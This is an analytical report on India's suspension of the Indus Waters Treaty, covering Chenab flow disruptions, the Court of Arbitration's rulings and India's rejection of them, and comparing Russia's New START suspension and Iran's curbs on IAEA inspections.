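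In June 2025 Pakistan gave the Court of Arbitration graphs of the Chenab's flow since the suspension. They showed two large swings, one at the start of May and another from the end of May into June. Pakistan said the emptying and refilling of the reservoir at Baglihar, an Indian hydroelectric plant upstream, had "almost certainly" caused them, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The treaty permits Baglihar 37.5 million cubic metres of working storage, the part of a reservoir that operators fill and empty to match demand for electricity. Pakistan believed India had also drained much of the dead storage, the water below the working storage, which operators normally leave alone. It based this partly on spikes in the river's sediment.

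Pakistan said "with a high degree of confidence" that India had broken paragraph 15(ii) of Annexure D, which requires a plant on Baglihar's stretch of the Chenab to release between 50 and 130 per cent of the water it receives in any 24-hour period. Pakistan's commissioner had asked India for an explanation on 27 May and received no reply by the time of the filing. The arbitrators recorded these claims as Pakistan's position and did not rule on them in that award.

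Sediment is a clue because engineers sometimes flush a reservoir. They open low gates and let the level drop, so that the current scours out silt that has settled on the bottom. Downstream, the river first surges with muddy water and then shrinks while the reservoir refills. An opinion article in The News, a Pakistani newspaper, gives figures for Marala that fit this pattern. In May 2025 the flow there jumped to 78,276 cusecs and then fell to 1,527, with no rainfall to explain either. (A cusec is one cubic foot per second, and 1,000 cusecs are about 28 cubic metres per second.)

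Evidence from the Indian side also supports Pakistan's account of the first swing. Reuters reported in early May 2025, citing unnamed sources, that India had flushed the reservoirs at Baglihar and Salal over three days from 1 May without telling Pakistan. Salal is the last large Indian dam on the Chenab before the border. Silt has filled most of its reservoir, partly because India agreed in 1978, after Pakistan objected to the design, to seal the low outlets meant for flushing.

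In his June 2026 speech, Shah said India had begun to reopen low-level outlets, which would let it empty and refill reservoirs repeatedly. Peoples' Review quotes him as saying this work was at Marala, but Marala belongs to Pakistan, so he probably meant Salal.

A third episode came that winter. The German broadcaster DW reported that, according to Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, the Chenab's flow had varied abruptly between 7 and 15 December 2025. The News reported that the flow at Marala fell to between 870 and 1,000 cusecs for four consecutive days. The lowest flows for those dates in the previous ten years were between 4,018 and 4,406 cusecs, according to the Pakistani news site Nukta. Nukta also reported that satellite images suggested India had partly emptied and then refilled Baglihar. The river returned to its ten-year range on 17 December, according to Pakistan's Press Information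 Department.

The size of the shortfall supports Pakistan's explanation. Over four days, the measured flow fell short of the ten-year minimum by a total of 30 to 35 million cubic metres, slightly less than Baglihar's permitted working storage. India could therefore have caused the shortfall by refilling that storage, without refilling the dead storage. It would probably still have broken the treaty, because the flow at Marala was less than a quarter of the ten-year minimum, and the treaty requires the plant to release at least half of its inflow each day. That conclusion assumes that the river above the dam was not unusually low and that nobody took much water out between the dam and the gauge.

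India has answered that the variations are consistent with normal hydropower operations, according to The News, which does not name an official. Run-of-river plants do cause daily swings in flow because they store water for hours of peak demand, but that does not easily explain four days of very low flow. India could test its explanation by publishing Baglihar's reservoir levels and releases, which are among the figures Article VI requires it to send.

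A further drop in spring 2026 was harder to interpret. A former Pakistani commissioner, Jamaat Ali Shah, told The News that India might have released less water from Baglihar or Salal, carried out maintenance, or taken more water into the Ranbir Canal near Jammu. He said only the treaty's procedures could settle the question. The current commissioner told the Islamabad seminar that he was not "overclaiming causation" and that Pakistan was asking for operating data because the changes needed an explanation.

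### How much water India can hold back

These swings delayed water or released it early but took little of it away. According to Dawn's *India's 'abeyance' claim has no standing under treaty law*, Pakistan's commissioner said in January 2026 that the Chenab, Jhelum and Indus were reaching Pakistan in their natural pattern apart from three episodes, two in May and one in December 2025. Chatham House (2026), a London research institute, likewise describes India's restrictions on the flow as short-lived.

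According to the Indian water analyst Sinha (2026), in *After Abeyance*, the western rivers carried an average of 135.6 million acre-feet a year when the treaty was made. This is about 167 billion cubic metres, more than 4,000 times Baglihar's working storage. The Chenab would fill that storage in a little under four days at its ten-year minimum for mid-December, and in less than five hours at its May 2025 peak. India can therefore disrupt the river for a few days when it is low, which can hurt farmers who need water then, but it cannot hold back a season's supply.

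Sinha writes that people often misinterpret the suspension as giving India the ability to alter the western rivers significantly. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) likewise notes that without reservoirs, India can use little more of the rivers' water than before.

India is now trying to build that capacity. *India's Chenab Push Explained* (Vatsa, 2026) says that India has sped up projects in the Chenab basin since the suspension. Dawn's *Hard choices* (2026), an opinion article, says that India has moved completion dates and made funding more secure for several disputed hydroelectric plants. Four newer plants, Pakal Dul, Ratle, Kiru and Kwar, will add to those already on the western rivers, and Sinha argues that all these plants matter for their combined ability to store and regulate water. Several small reservoirs on one river, operated together, could shift its flow for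 longer than Baglihar can alone.

Other plans would take water out of the western rivers. The proposed Chenab-Beas tunnel would carry water from the Chenab into the Beas, one of India's eastern rivers. In July 2025 India was also considering a larger canal on the Chenab, according to Michigan Public (2025), a US radio station citing Reuters. ISAS (2026) mentions taking drinking water from the Chenab, large storage dams and the Tulbul barrage, a project on the Jhelum that India halted in the 1980s after Pakistan objected. Large-scale storage or diversion is still years away, according to *India-Pakistan Water Row* (Vatsa, 2026).

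The missing information matters most for these long-term works because a dam or tunnel is very hard to undo, while a few days of unexplained low water end when the reservoir is full. The treaty's advance notice and inspections were meant to let Pakistan object before construction began. In June 2026 Pakistan's foreign ministry complained that India had not consulted it about the new projects, and Dar called seventeen of them "tools for hydro-hegemony". Without designs or site visits, Pakistan has to judge the projects from satellite images, news reports and the river itself, and it may not learn what a plant can do until India starts to operate it.

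By late 2026 neither data sharing nor meetings had resumed. Ahmed and Saaliq (2026) reported in *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* that the Court of Arbitration had restricted how much concrete India may pour at Ratle, but India replied that the Court's rulings would have no effect on its projects. Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) reported in October that India's terms had not changed. Sinha advises India to avoid dramatic threats, treat the suspension as open-ended, and use it to build the storage it has lacked. If India follows that advice, it will gain more from the suspension the longer it lasts.

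## What the Court of Arbitration ruled and why India rejects it

India had rejected the Court of Arbitration long before it suspended the treaty. In December 2022 it told the World Bank that it did not recognise the Court's existence. The dispute over the Court began in 2016, when each country asked for a different procedure to settle the same disagreement about two dams.

### Two cases about the same dams

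Pakistan asked for a Court of Arbitration on 19 August 2016. It listed seven disputes about the Kishenganga plant, on a tributary of the Jhelum, and the Ratle plant, on the Chenab, according to the Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Competence of the Court* (2023). Several concerned pondage, the working storage that a run-of-river plant may hold. India planned pondage of 7.55 million cubic metres at Kishenganga and 23.86 million at Ratle, and Pakistan said India had used the wrong method to calculate both figures. Other disputes concerned gates and outlets deep in the dams. At Ratle, the bottom of the spillway gates would be about 31 metres below the top of the dead storage. Low gates let an operator empty far more of a reservoir than its working storage.

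India preferred to have an engineer decide, so on 4 October 2016 it asked the World Bank to appoint a Neutral Expert. India's questions were essentially identical to some of Pakistan's.

The Bank set up the Court first. Under the treaty, each country picks two of a Court's seven members, and the other three are neutral "umpires": a chairman, an engineer and an international lawyer. India did not name its members within the 30 days allowed, and did not take part in drawing lots to decide who would choose the umpires. In that case, the treaty lets the Bank nominate someone to draw the lots. The Bank's general counsel drew them in November 2016, and the choice of umpires fell to the Bank's president, the president of Imperial College London and the Chief Justice of the United States.

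A month later the Bank's president paused both processes to give the two governments time to find another way to settle the dispute, according to The Wire. The pause lasted until March 2022. That October the Bank appointed Michel Lino as Neutral Expert and Sean Murphy, an American professor, as chairman of the Court.

The Court has five members instead of seven because India's two seats are still empty. Pakistan chose two of the five, and India chose none. India could have corrected this imbalance. Under the Court's rules, it could have appointed its members as late as July 2023 and still objected to the Court's competence, meaning its power to hear the case.

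### India's objections and the ruling of July 2023

India argues that the treaty does not allow two proceedings on the same issues at once, and that the Neutral Expert is the proper one for Kishenganga and Ratle. It made this case in its letter to the World Bank of 21 December 2022. It has never appeared at a hearing, although in January 2024 it wrote to the Court's registrar to object to a site visit and to dispute the Court's competence, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The arbitrators treated the 2022 letter as a formal plea and identified six objections in it:

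- The Court could not rule on its own competence.
- No "dispute" had arisen in the treaty's sense of the word.
- Pakistan had not met the treaty's requirements for starting an arbitration.
- The appointment of the Court's members did not follow the treaty's rules.
- A Neutral Expert was already dealing with the matter.
- There was no "necessity" for a Court.

After a three-day hearing that India did not attend, the arbitrators unanimously rejected all six on 6 July 2023.

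The arbitrators answered the first objection by citing Annexure G of the treaty, which lets a Court of Arbitration decide "all questions relating to its competence". India accepted that rule when it ratified the treaty. The arbitrators called this India's "standing consent" and concluded that neither country alone could interpret the limits of that consent.

The fifth objection is closest to India's main complaint. Pakistan had requested arbitration more than six weeks before India requested a Neutral Expert. The arbitrators held that once a country has properly started an arbitration, there is a strong presumption that later events, such as the appointment of a Neutral Expert, do not end it. Otherwise, a country could stop an arbitration it disliked by requesting a Neutral Expert.

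India's worry about parallel proceedings is still reasonable, because two bodies could give opposite answers about the same spillway. The Court tried to reduce this risk. In February 2023 Murphy wrote to Lino proposing that they coordinate. India sent Lino two letters opposing the idea, and in May he replied that coordination would not be desirable at that time. The arbitrators then divided their work into phases and took general questions of interpretation first.

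On 7 January 2025, Lino ruled that a Neutral Expert may decide India's questions and said he would go on to answer them. He also wrote that the Court's questions "are put at a higher level" than his and that answering them would not fully settle his, according to the 2025 award published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The overlap was therefore smaller than India's objection suggests. *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2026) announced a further ruling by the Court, issued on 15 May 2026, on how much pondage a plant may have, so the overlap may have grown since.

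The Court has not tried to stop the Neutral Expert. It has taken no position on whether the Bank was right to appoint him, but has said that he may be competent because both countries consented, India by requesting him and Pakistan by taking part. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague provides the secretariat for both cases. Its case page, *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)*, lists India as the claimant and the case as pending.

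### June 2025: whether India could stop the case

When India announced the suspension in April 2025, the arbitration had been under way for more than two years. On 16 May the Court asked both countries whether the announcement affected its power to continue. Pakistan replied and India did not. The Court ruled on 27 June that it still had the power to hear the case.

The court gave two reasons. One was that the treaty has no provision for abeyance or suspension and was meant to make the settlement of disputes compulsory and final. The arbitrators found it hard to see how such a system could work if either country could suspend a case after it had begun.

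The other reason was the customary-law rule that a court's jurisdiction depends on the situation on the day a case begins, and later events do not remove it. This case began on 19 August 2016. The arbitrators cited several judgments of the International Court of Justice, including one from a 1972 case between India and Pakistan. In that case, India challenged the power of the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, to hear a complaint. The International Court's judges said that a country cannot disable a treaty's dispute clauses merely by declaring the treaty suspended, since one purpose of those clauses may be to test whether the suspension is valid. Otherwise a state could suspend a treaty and then claim that nobody had the power to judge whether the suspension was lawful.

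The 1972 reasoning goes further than the rule about dates, which protects only cases that have already begun. Pakistan was fortunate to have one. Without that case, Pakistan would have had to rely on the 1972 reasoning to start a new one after the suspension, and it might have waited a long time for a court, since the existing court took six years to set up.

The arbitrators applied the same conclusion to the Neutral Expert. They added that even the country that started a case cannot end it alone, and India had started the Neutral Expert's case.

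In its June 2025 ruling, the Court of Arbitration did not decide whether the suspension was lawful. It said it did not need to determine what India meant by "abeyance", or whether a breach by Pakistan, changed circumstances or the law of countermeasures could justify the suspension. Much of the press missed this. Dawn's *Govt hails Hague court’s award*, published that August, said the Court had held that India could not unilaterally hold the treaty in abeyance. The Express Tribune's *Indus Waters Treaty at the crossroads* said the Court had found the treaty fully in force.

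The mistake is understandable because the arbitrators did write that the treaty's text shows an intent to prevent either country from changing its rights and obligations alone. But general treaty law allows suspension on a few grounds even when a treaty does not mention suspension, and the Court left those grounds for later. The World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, had made a similarly fine distinction in May 2025, when he said that the treaty was "not suspended" but "technically called something in abeyance".

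### August 2026: whether the suspension was lawful

In March 2026 Pakistan asked the Court to rule on the treaty's status and to restrict construction at Ratle. The arbitrators held a three-day hearing that ended on 28 April. India did not respond to their invitation, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). The arbitrators therefore worked out India's case from its letters to Pakistan and the Neutral Expert and from its officials' public statements.

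On 31 August the Court ruled unanimously that no ground it had examined could justify suspending or ending the treaty. According to the Court's press release, quoted by Arab News, the treaty "remains fully in force" and India must observe its obligations.

The arbitrators had to decide what "abeyance" meant. They noted that the word is not in the treaty and has no technical meaning in international law, and concluded that it could only mean India had suspended or terminated the treaty on its own, as the Swiss law professor Ziegler (2026) reports in *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement*. This removed the legal advantage that some Indian lawyers had seen in the word's vagueness. The judges in the Danube case had treated Hungary's choice of words in much the same way.

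ThePrint reports that the arbitrators addressed each possible justification for the suspension. They started with Article XII, which lets neither country suspend or end the treaty alone. They said India's appeal to its sovereignty did not change this, because no rule lets a state suspend a treaty on the basis of sovereignty and all states must perform the treaties that bind them.

Two of India's complaints were about Pakistan's conduct under the treaty. The first was that Pakistan had refused to renegotiate. The arbitrators found that the treaty doesn't oblige either country to negotiate amendments, so refusing could not be a material breach. They also found letters in which Pakistan had said it was willing to discuss adjustments. The second complaint was that Pakistan had obstructed Indian projects with constant objections and legal cases. The arbitrators found that India's rights on the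 western rivers were never absolute, because the treaty expressly lets Pakistan object and take disputes to a third party. India had not alleged that Pakistan abused these procedures, and the Permanent Indus Commission's records gave no basis for finding that Pakistan had broken the treaty by using them.

The arbitrators acknowledged that India's allegation that Pakistan supports terrorism was serious, but did not decide whether it was true. They held that even if it was, supporting terrorism would not be a material breach of this treaty, which deals only with the use of the rivers. India also claimed that insecurity had kept it from using its rights. The arbitrators found no evidence that terrorism had impeded its hydroelectric plants on the western rivers, and noted that India had built many and was building more.

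India's list of changed circumstances had grown to include population, energy needs, dam technology, terrorism and climate change. The arbitrators rejected all of them because each was foreseeable in 1960, was not central to the two countries' consent, or did not radically alter India's duties. The same argument had failed in the Danube case, where the political change was greater.

The arbitrators then rejected armed conflict as a justification for the suspension. They found that no such conflict existed at the time of the ruling, and that a treaty of this type would continue to operate during one anyway. The Indus treaty had already operated through several conflicts since 1960. Pakistan had relied on work by the International Law Commission, which presumes that certain kinds of treaty survive a war, including those on international rivers and on the peaceful settlement of disputes.

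Countermeasures were the last possible justification, and the main one for a grievance such as terrorism that lies outside the treaty's subject. The arbitrators held that India had not met the conditions for countermeasures, finding that the suspension would impair India's human rights obligations, prevent the two countries from resuming performance of the treaty, and disable its procedures for settling disputes. The second finding concerns reversibility, which the judges in the Danube case had left undecided. The third suggests that a country taking a countermeasure must keep the treaty's dispute procedures in operation, as Pakistan had argued in 2025.

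The arbitrators heard only Pakistan's side, which mainly weakens their findings of fact. India might have produced evidence that attacks had delayed particular projects, or that Pakistan had made some of its objections in bad faith. India's absence made little difference to the findings that rest on the treaty's wording, including that the treaty provides no right to suspend it and no duty to renegotiate. Those findings would probably have defeated most of its case even if India had appeared.

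### The order on the Ratle dam

On the same day, the Court issued an order to protect Pakistan's position while the Neutral Expert decides whether Ratle's design complies with the treaty. Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* says his decision is due in July 2027. India's schedule showed that workers would finish most of the major concreting before then, and the arbitrators noted that removing reinforced concrete would be extremely difficult and costly.

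At this stage Pakistan had to show only that its claims were plausible, not prove that the design broke the treaty. The arbitrators found that its objections to the spillway, the power intake, the freeboard (the height of the dam above the highest water level) and the operating pool met this standard.

Pakistan had asked for five measures, and the arbitrators unanimously granted three of them with changes:

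- India may not pour concrete for the dam wall above a set level.
- The same kind of limit applies to the power intake, the structure that takes water to the turbines.
- India must tell Pakistan, the Court and the Neutral Expert about any change to its construction schedule.

The two limits on concrete last until 90 days after the Neutral Expert's final decision, so until about October 2027 if he keeps to his timetable. India must report changes only until the decision. The arbitrators imposed this duty because the concrete limits depend on the schedule and India had stopped volunteering updates. They refused the other two measures as unnecessary.

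India must "limit work" at the plant's site, in the words of The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026). It can continue with parts of the project that the measures do not cover, so some reports overstated the order when they said that India had to halt construction.

The arbitrators said their power to order interim measures extends to protecting the Neutral Expert's proceedings, although it is unusual for one body to protect a case before another. Their order protects a process that India asked for and calls the correct one.

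### India's reply

India rejected both decisions the same day. Its foreign ministry said the World Bank had set up the Court "in patent breach" of the treaty. India had already rejected the Court's awards of August 2025 and May 2026.

The foreign ministry's statement combines two arguments. The first is that this particular Court is illegitimate because of how the Bank created it. That is a legal argument about the wording of Article IX, on which reasonable lawyers could disagree. But the treaty gives the Court the power to decide such questions, and India chose not to argue its side there.

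India's second argument is that no such court can rule on its "sovereign decisions". This would apply equally to a court that India had helped to appoint, so it makes the first argument, about the Court's membership, less important. If suspending a treaty were a sovereign decision beyond review, no state could ever use a dispute clause to challenge a suspension. The International Court of Justice refused to accept that result in 1972.

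India's refusal to take part does not make the award less binding in law. Under Annexure G, an award "shall be final and binding upon the Parties with respect to that dispute". ThePrint writes that awards are final and binding only when both countries agree to how the tribunal was formed, but the annexure has no such condition. The treaty also has a procedure for filling seats when a country will not cooperate, which would be pointless if that country could escape the result by staying away.

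### What the ruling has changed

So far the ruling has changed little on the rivers. India has not resumed sending data or attending meetings. Eleven days after the ruling, Ali (2026) wrote in *Beyond abeyance* that the treaty remained legally in force but was "increasingly dysfunctional in practice". It is unclear whether India has kept to the concrete limits at Ratle. The order relies on India to report changes to its schedule, and Pakistan has no inspectors at the site.

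Several analysts who spoke to DW expected this. In Krishnan (2026), *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters*, Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, said the ruling would not alter India's course. Shanthie Mariet D'Souza, founder of the Mantraya think tank, said it placed "no enforceable constraint on India", partly because the Permanent Court of Arbitration is an administrative body. The court's secretariat is administrative, but the ruling came from the five arbitrators, whose authority comes from the treaty. She is still right about enforcement, because the arbitrators cannot make India comply.

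Others saw some value in the ruling for Pakistan. Ayesha Siddiqa, a Pakistani political scientist at King's College London, told Krishnan that it might be impossible to implement but gave Pakistan "a moral edge". She thought India would struggle to justify its position abroad because it has accepted international rulings in other disputes. Uttam Kumar Sinha, the Indian water analyst, expected Pakistan to use the ruling in international forums, and called the contest "lawfare". He said India had moved from disputing the treaty's meaning to challenging the authority of its dispute procedures.

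The ruling also has legal consequences that do not depend on India's cooperation. Before August 2026, India could say that its duties were on hold and that nobody had ruled otherwise. Now, if India withholds river data or blocks an inspection that the treaty requires, Pakistan can treat this as a breach without first proving that the treaty still applies. That would help Pakistan if it later claimed compensation or took countermeasures. It would also strengthen Pakistan's position in any talks, because India could no longer credibly present lifting the suspension as a concession.

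These benefits are modest for a country that wants water data and a say in the design of dams. But a state that takes part in a case may not comply either. Hungary and Slovakia agreed to go to court, argued their cases in full, and still did not carry out much of the judgment. India's absence makes it easier for its government to dismiss the ruling at home, but is probably not the main reason India refuses to comply. India wants a different treaty, which no ruling on the existing one could provide.

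The Neutral Expert's decision will be a harder test of India's stated objections, because India asked for his appointment and has defended his role for a decade. If he finds that Ratle's design breaks the treaty, India could not say that the World Bank imposed him. It could still refuse to change the dam by arguing that the treaty is in abeyance, but it would then be rejecting the procedure it chose.

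## Inspections halted while the treaty stands: New START in 2023 and Iran in 2025

Russia and Iran have each stopped inspections under a treaty while saying they remained parties to it. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States. In 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Unlike India, both countries could have withdrawn under an exit clause.

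### What New START limited and how each side checked

The United States and Russia signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It covered strategic weapons, meaning long-range missiles and bombers and the warheads they carry. From February 2018, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), each country could have no more than:

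- 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 deployed warheads, with each bomber counting as one warhead whatever it could carry
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, whether deployed or not.

The last limit was meant to stop either country from keeping a large reserve of launchers that it could deploy quickly.

Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile's nose cone. The treaty therefore required the two countries to exchange databases every March and September that included the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between exchanges, they notified each other when a missile moved or went in or out of service.

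Each country also had to accept 18 inspections a year, according to *U.S. says Russia’s suspension of new START treaty “invalid”*, from the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform. In one type of inspection, the host declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. They could check at most ten missiles a year this way, but the host could not predict which ones, so a false declaration was risky. The two countries also shared telemetry (flight data a missile transmits during a test) from up to five launches a year. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, met at least twice a year to discuss problems.

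Article XIV of New START allowed either country to withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. The withdrawing country had to describe those events in a notice, and the treaty would end three months after the other country received it. The treaty had no provision for suspension.

### Russia's suspension

The United States and Russia had not inspected each other since early 2020, when the pandemic interrupted the visits. The United States said it was ready to receive Russian inspectors again from June 2022. That August, Russia refused an American inspection, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, Russia called off a November meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission in Egypt, first describing it as postponed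 and later refusing to set a new date because of American actions over the war in Ukraine.

On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russia's compliance. Russia's foreign ministry replied on 8 February that it would make no concessions until Washington "reviews its hostile policy towards Russia", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Like India, Russia had stopped much of the routine cooperation before it announced a suspension.

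President Vladimir Putin announced the suspension in a speech on 21 February 2023, and Russia formally notified the United States a week later. Putin accused the United States of trying to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia and of meddling with Russian nuclear facilities, according to The Washington Times (2023). Russia would resume participating only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, and it wanted Britain and France to join future arms control talks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russia stopped taking part in verification but said that it would keep to the treaty's central limits.

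An article on the US legal site Lawfare argues that Russia stayed in the treaty so that it could offer to comply again in return for American concessions over Ukraine. Withdrawal would have given up that leverage and freed the United States from the limits after three months. Russia would also have had to name extraordinary events related to nuclear arms. The accusation about nuclear facilities might have qualified, but American support for Ukraine's army would have been harder to present as such an event.

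### The American response

On 14 March 2023 the United States told Russia in a diplomatic note that the suspension was "legally invalid" and that Russia was still bound by the treaty. The State Department assumed this conclusion in its later reports to Congress.

General treaty law supports the American view. The United States had not consented to a suspension, and Russia's main grievance, American support for Ukraine, was not a breach of New START. Russia would also have had a weak case that the collapse of relations after the invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, since the judges in the Danube case had found that the end of communism did not qualify as one.

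Withdrawal would have released both countries from the limits, while Russia's suspension kept American inspectors out and left the American limits in place. Suspension was therefore not simply a milder form of withdrawal. This weakens a possible defense of Russia, that a country free to leave on three months' notice must also be free to do something less drastic. No court considered these arguments, because New START did not provide for one. In March 2023 the United States asked for an emergency session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, and Russia refused.

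The United States responded with four countermeasures, described in the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). In the first, on 30 March 2023, it withheld its half-yearly data after confirming that Russia would not send its own. On 15 May it published its totals for the categories covered by the treaty's central limits, a small part of the withheld data.

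The other three took effect on 1 June. The United States stopped sending notifications about the status and location of its missiles and launchers. It revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, along with the flight clearances for their aircraft. It also said it would not provide telemetry, but this changed little because the treaty required exchanges only for an agreed number of launches, and Russia had refused to meet to set that number. The United States continued to tell Russia about missile launches and major exercises, as separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 require, and it kept to New START's central limits.

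These measures meet the conditions for countermeasures much better than India's suspension does. Each one matched something Russia had already stopped doing. The United States announced them in advance and promised to reverse them if Russia complied. They still did not bring Russia back into compliance, and they left Russia with less information about American forces too.

### What each side could still know

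In its last declaration, Russia reported 540 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,549 deployed warheads, and 759 launchers and bombers in total as of 1 September 2022, according to *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*. These figures put Russia well below the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but only one warhead below the limit of 1,550.

American confidence in Russian compliance then declined gradually. The State Department found no significant Russian activity above the limits as of July 2023, but warned that its confidence "will diminish over time" without verification, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. In its report on 2024, the department could no longer say whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit. It had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but judged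 that Russia was probably close to 1,550 warheads for much of the year and may have exceeded that number slightly at times.

Routine operations are enough to explain that doubt. The warhead count falls when a crew unloads a submarine's missiles for long maintenance, and rises when another submarine returns to service. Notifications used to report these changes as they happened. Without them or a recent total to start from, American analysts could not tell whether Russia was above or below 1,550 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists notes that they reached even this judgment by "national technical means", the satellites and other classified sensors that a country operates itself.

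The State Department acknowledged that full verification would not have removed all uncertainty. It also concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security, since a few extra warheads make little difference to arsenals of this size. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it intended to respect the limits, but it would not discuss American concerns or provide information that might have settled them.

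Russia probably lost less information than the United States did. It had the American totals from May 2023, and independent researchers publish detailed estimates of American forces. The Federation of American Scientists writes, for example, that all 400 deployed American land-based missiles carry one warhead each. But Russia could no longer send inspectors to confirm these figures.

### The treaty's expiry and what followed

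New START was due to last ten years, with an option to extend it by up to five. In early 2021, Presidents Joe Biden and Putin extended it by the full five years, so it had to end on 5 February 2026.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump called the proposal a "good idea", but the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). For the first time since 1972, no treaty capped the two countries' strategic weapons. On 11 February 2026 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would still respect the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them.

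The American government objected to keeping New START mainly because the treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or include China, which is expanding its arsenal. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026" (RFE/RL, 2026).

The danger of having no treaty depends partly on breakout time, the time a state that stops complying needs to gain the advantage the treaty denied it. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. It could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines, but this would take many months because each submarine must return to port. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries loaded everything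 they could, each arsenal might nearly double. Loading bombers is the fastest option, but New START did not prevent it, because a fully loaded bomber still counted as one warhead.

Negotiations on a replacement for New START have not begun. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Daryl Kimball writes in the Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said the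 day after the summit that the meeting might be a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well.

Ryabkov had also rejected what he called "compartmentalization", negotiating over nuclear weapons separately from other disputes. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. Linking nuclear talks to other disputes has therefore become an obstacle to reaching new agreements as well as keeping existing ones.

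### Iran's safeguards agreement and the law of July 2025

Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons, so it must have a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under this agreement, Iran reports what nuclear material it has, provides the designs of its nuclear facilities, and admits inspectors who compare its reports with what they find. The agreement remains in force as long as Iran stays in the NPT.

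On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, including several of its nuclear facilities, and the United States later joined the strikes. The fighting lasted until 24 June. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stopped its verification work and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2025). Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency on 25 June, and the president approved it on 2 July. Inspectors now needed permission from the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body, according to SpaceWar.

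The bombing stopped the inspections before the law did. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi called that first interruption "inevitable" (IAEA, 2025). The law mattered more after the fighting ended, because it made the inspectors' return a political decision.

### What inspectors lost sight of

Iran has not sent the agency updated reports on its nuclear material since the attacks began. The most important gap concerns uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is technically close to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons usually require. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium on 13 June 2025. In September 2026 the agency said it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

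Inspectors have also never seen one of Iran's enrichment facilities, at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about it in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked. The agency does not know whether the strikes damaged it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). In November 2026 the agency was still asking for the facility's design. It had also seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where it believes Iran keeps much of its enriched uranium, but could not tell what the vehicles were carrying.

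By November 2025 inspectors had inspected many of the facilities that the June attacks had not hit, according to the IAEA (2025). Their access shrank after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In September 2026, Grossi said inspectors had had virtually no access to Iran's nuclear facilities for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

### Iran's security argument and the agency's reply

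Iran says normal inspections cannot continue at sites that other countries have bombed and may bomb again. In September 2025 its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the safeguards agreement has no provision for this situation. He said Iran would remain in the NPT and would continue cooperating through "new arrangements" once its security concerns had been met. A year later Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

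In November 2026 Iran went further and said it had no obligation to accept full monitoring while the United States threatened to attack it, according to Political Wire's *Iran Hardens Line Against Nuclear Monitoring* (2026), which quotes Bloomberg.

The agency replied that a national law can create duties inside Iran but not for the agency. The safeguards agreement was still in force, and in a speech published by the IAEA (2025), Grossi called it the only legally binding treaty on the matter. He offered to take Iran's concerns into account when arranging inspections. In October 2026 he told the UN Security Council that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

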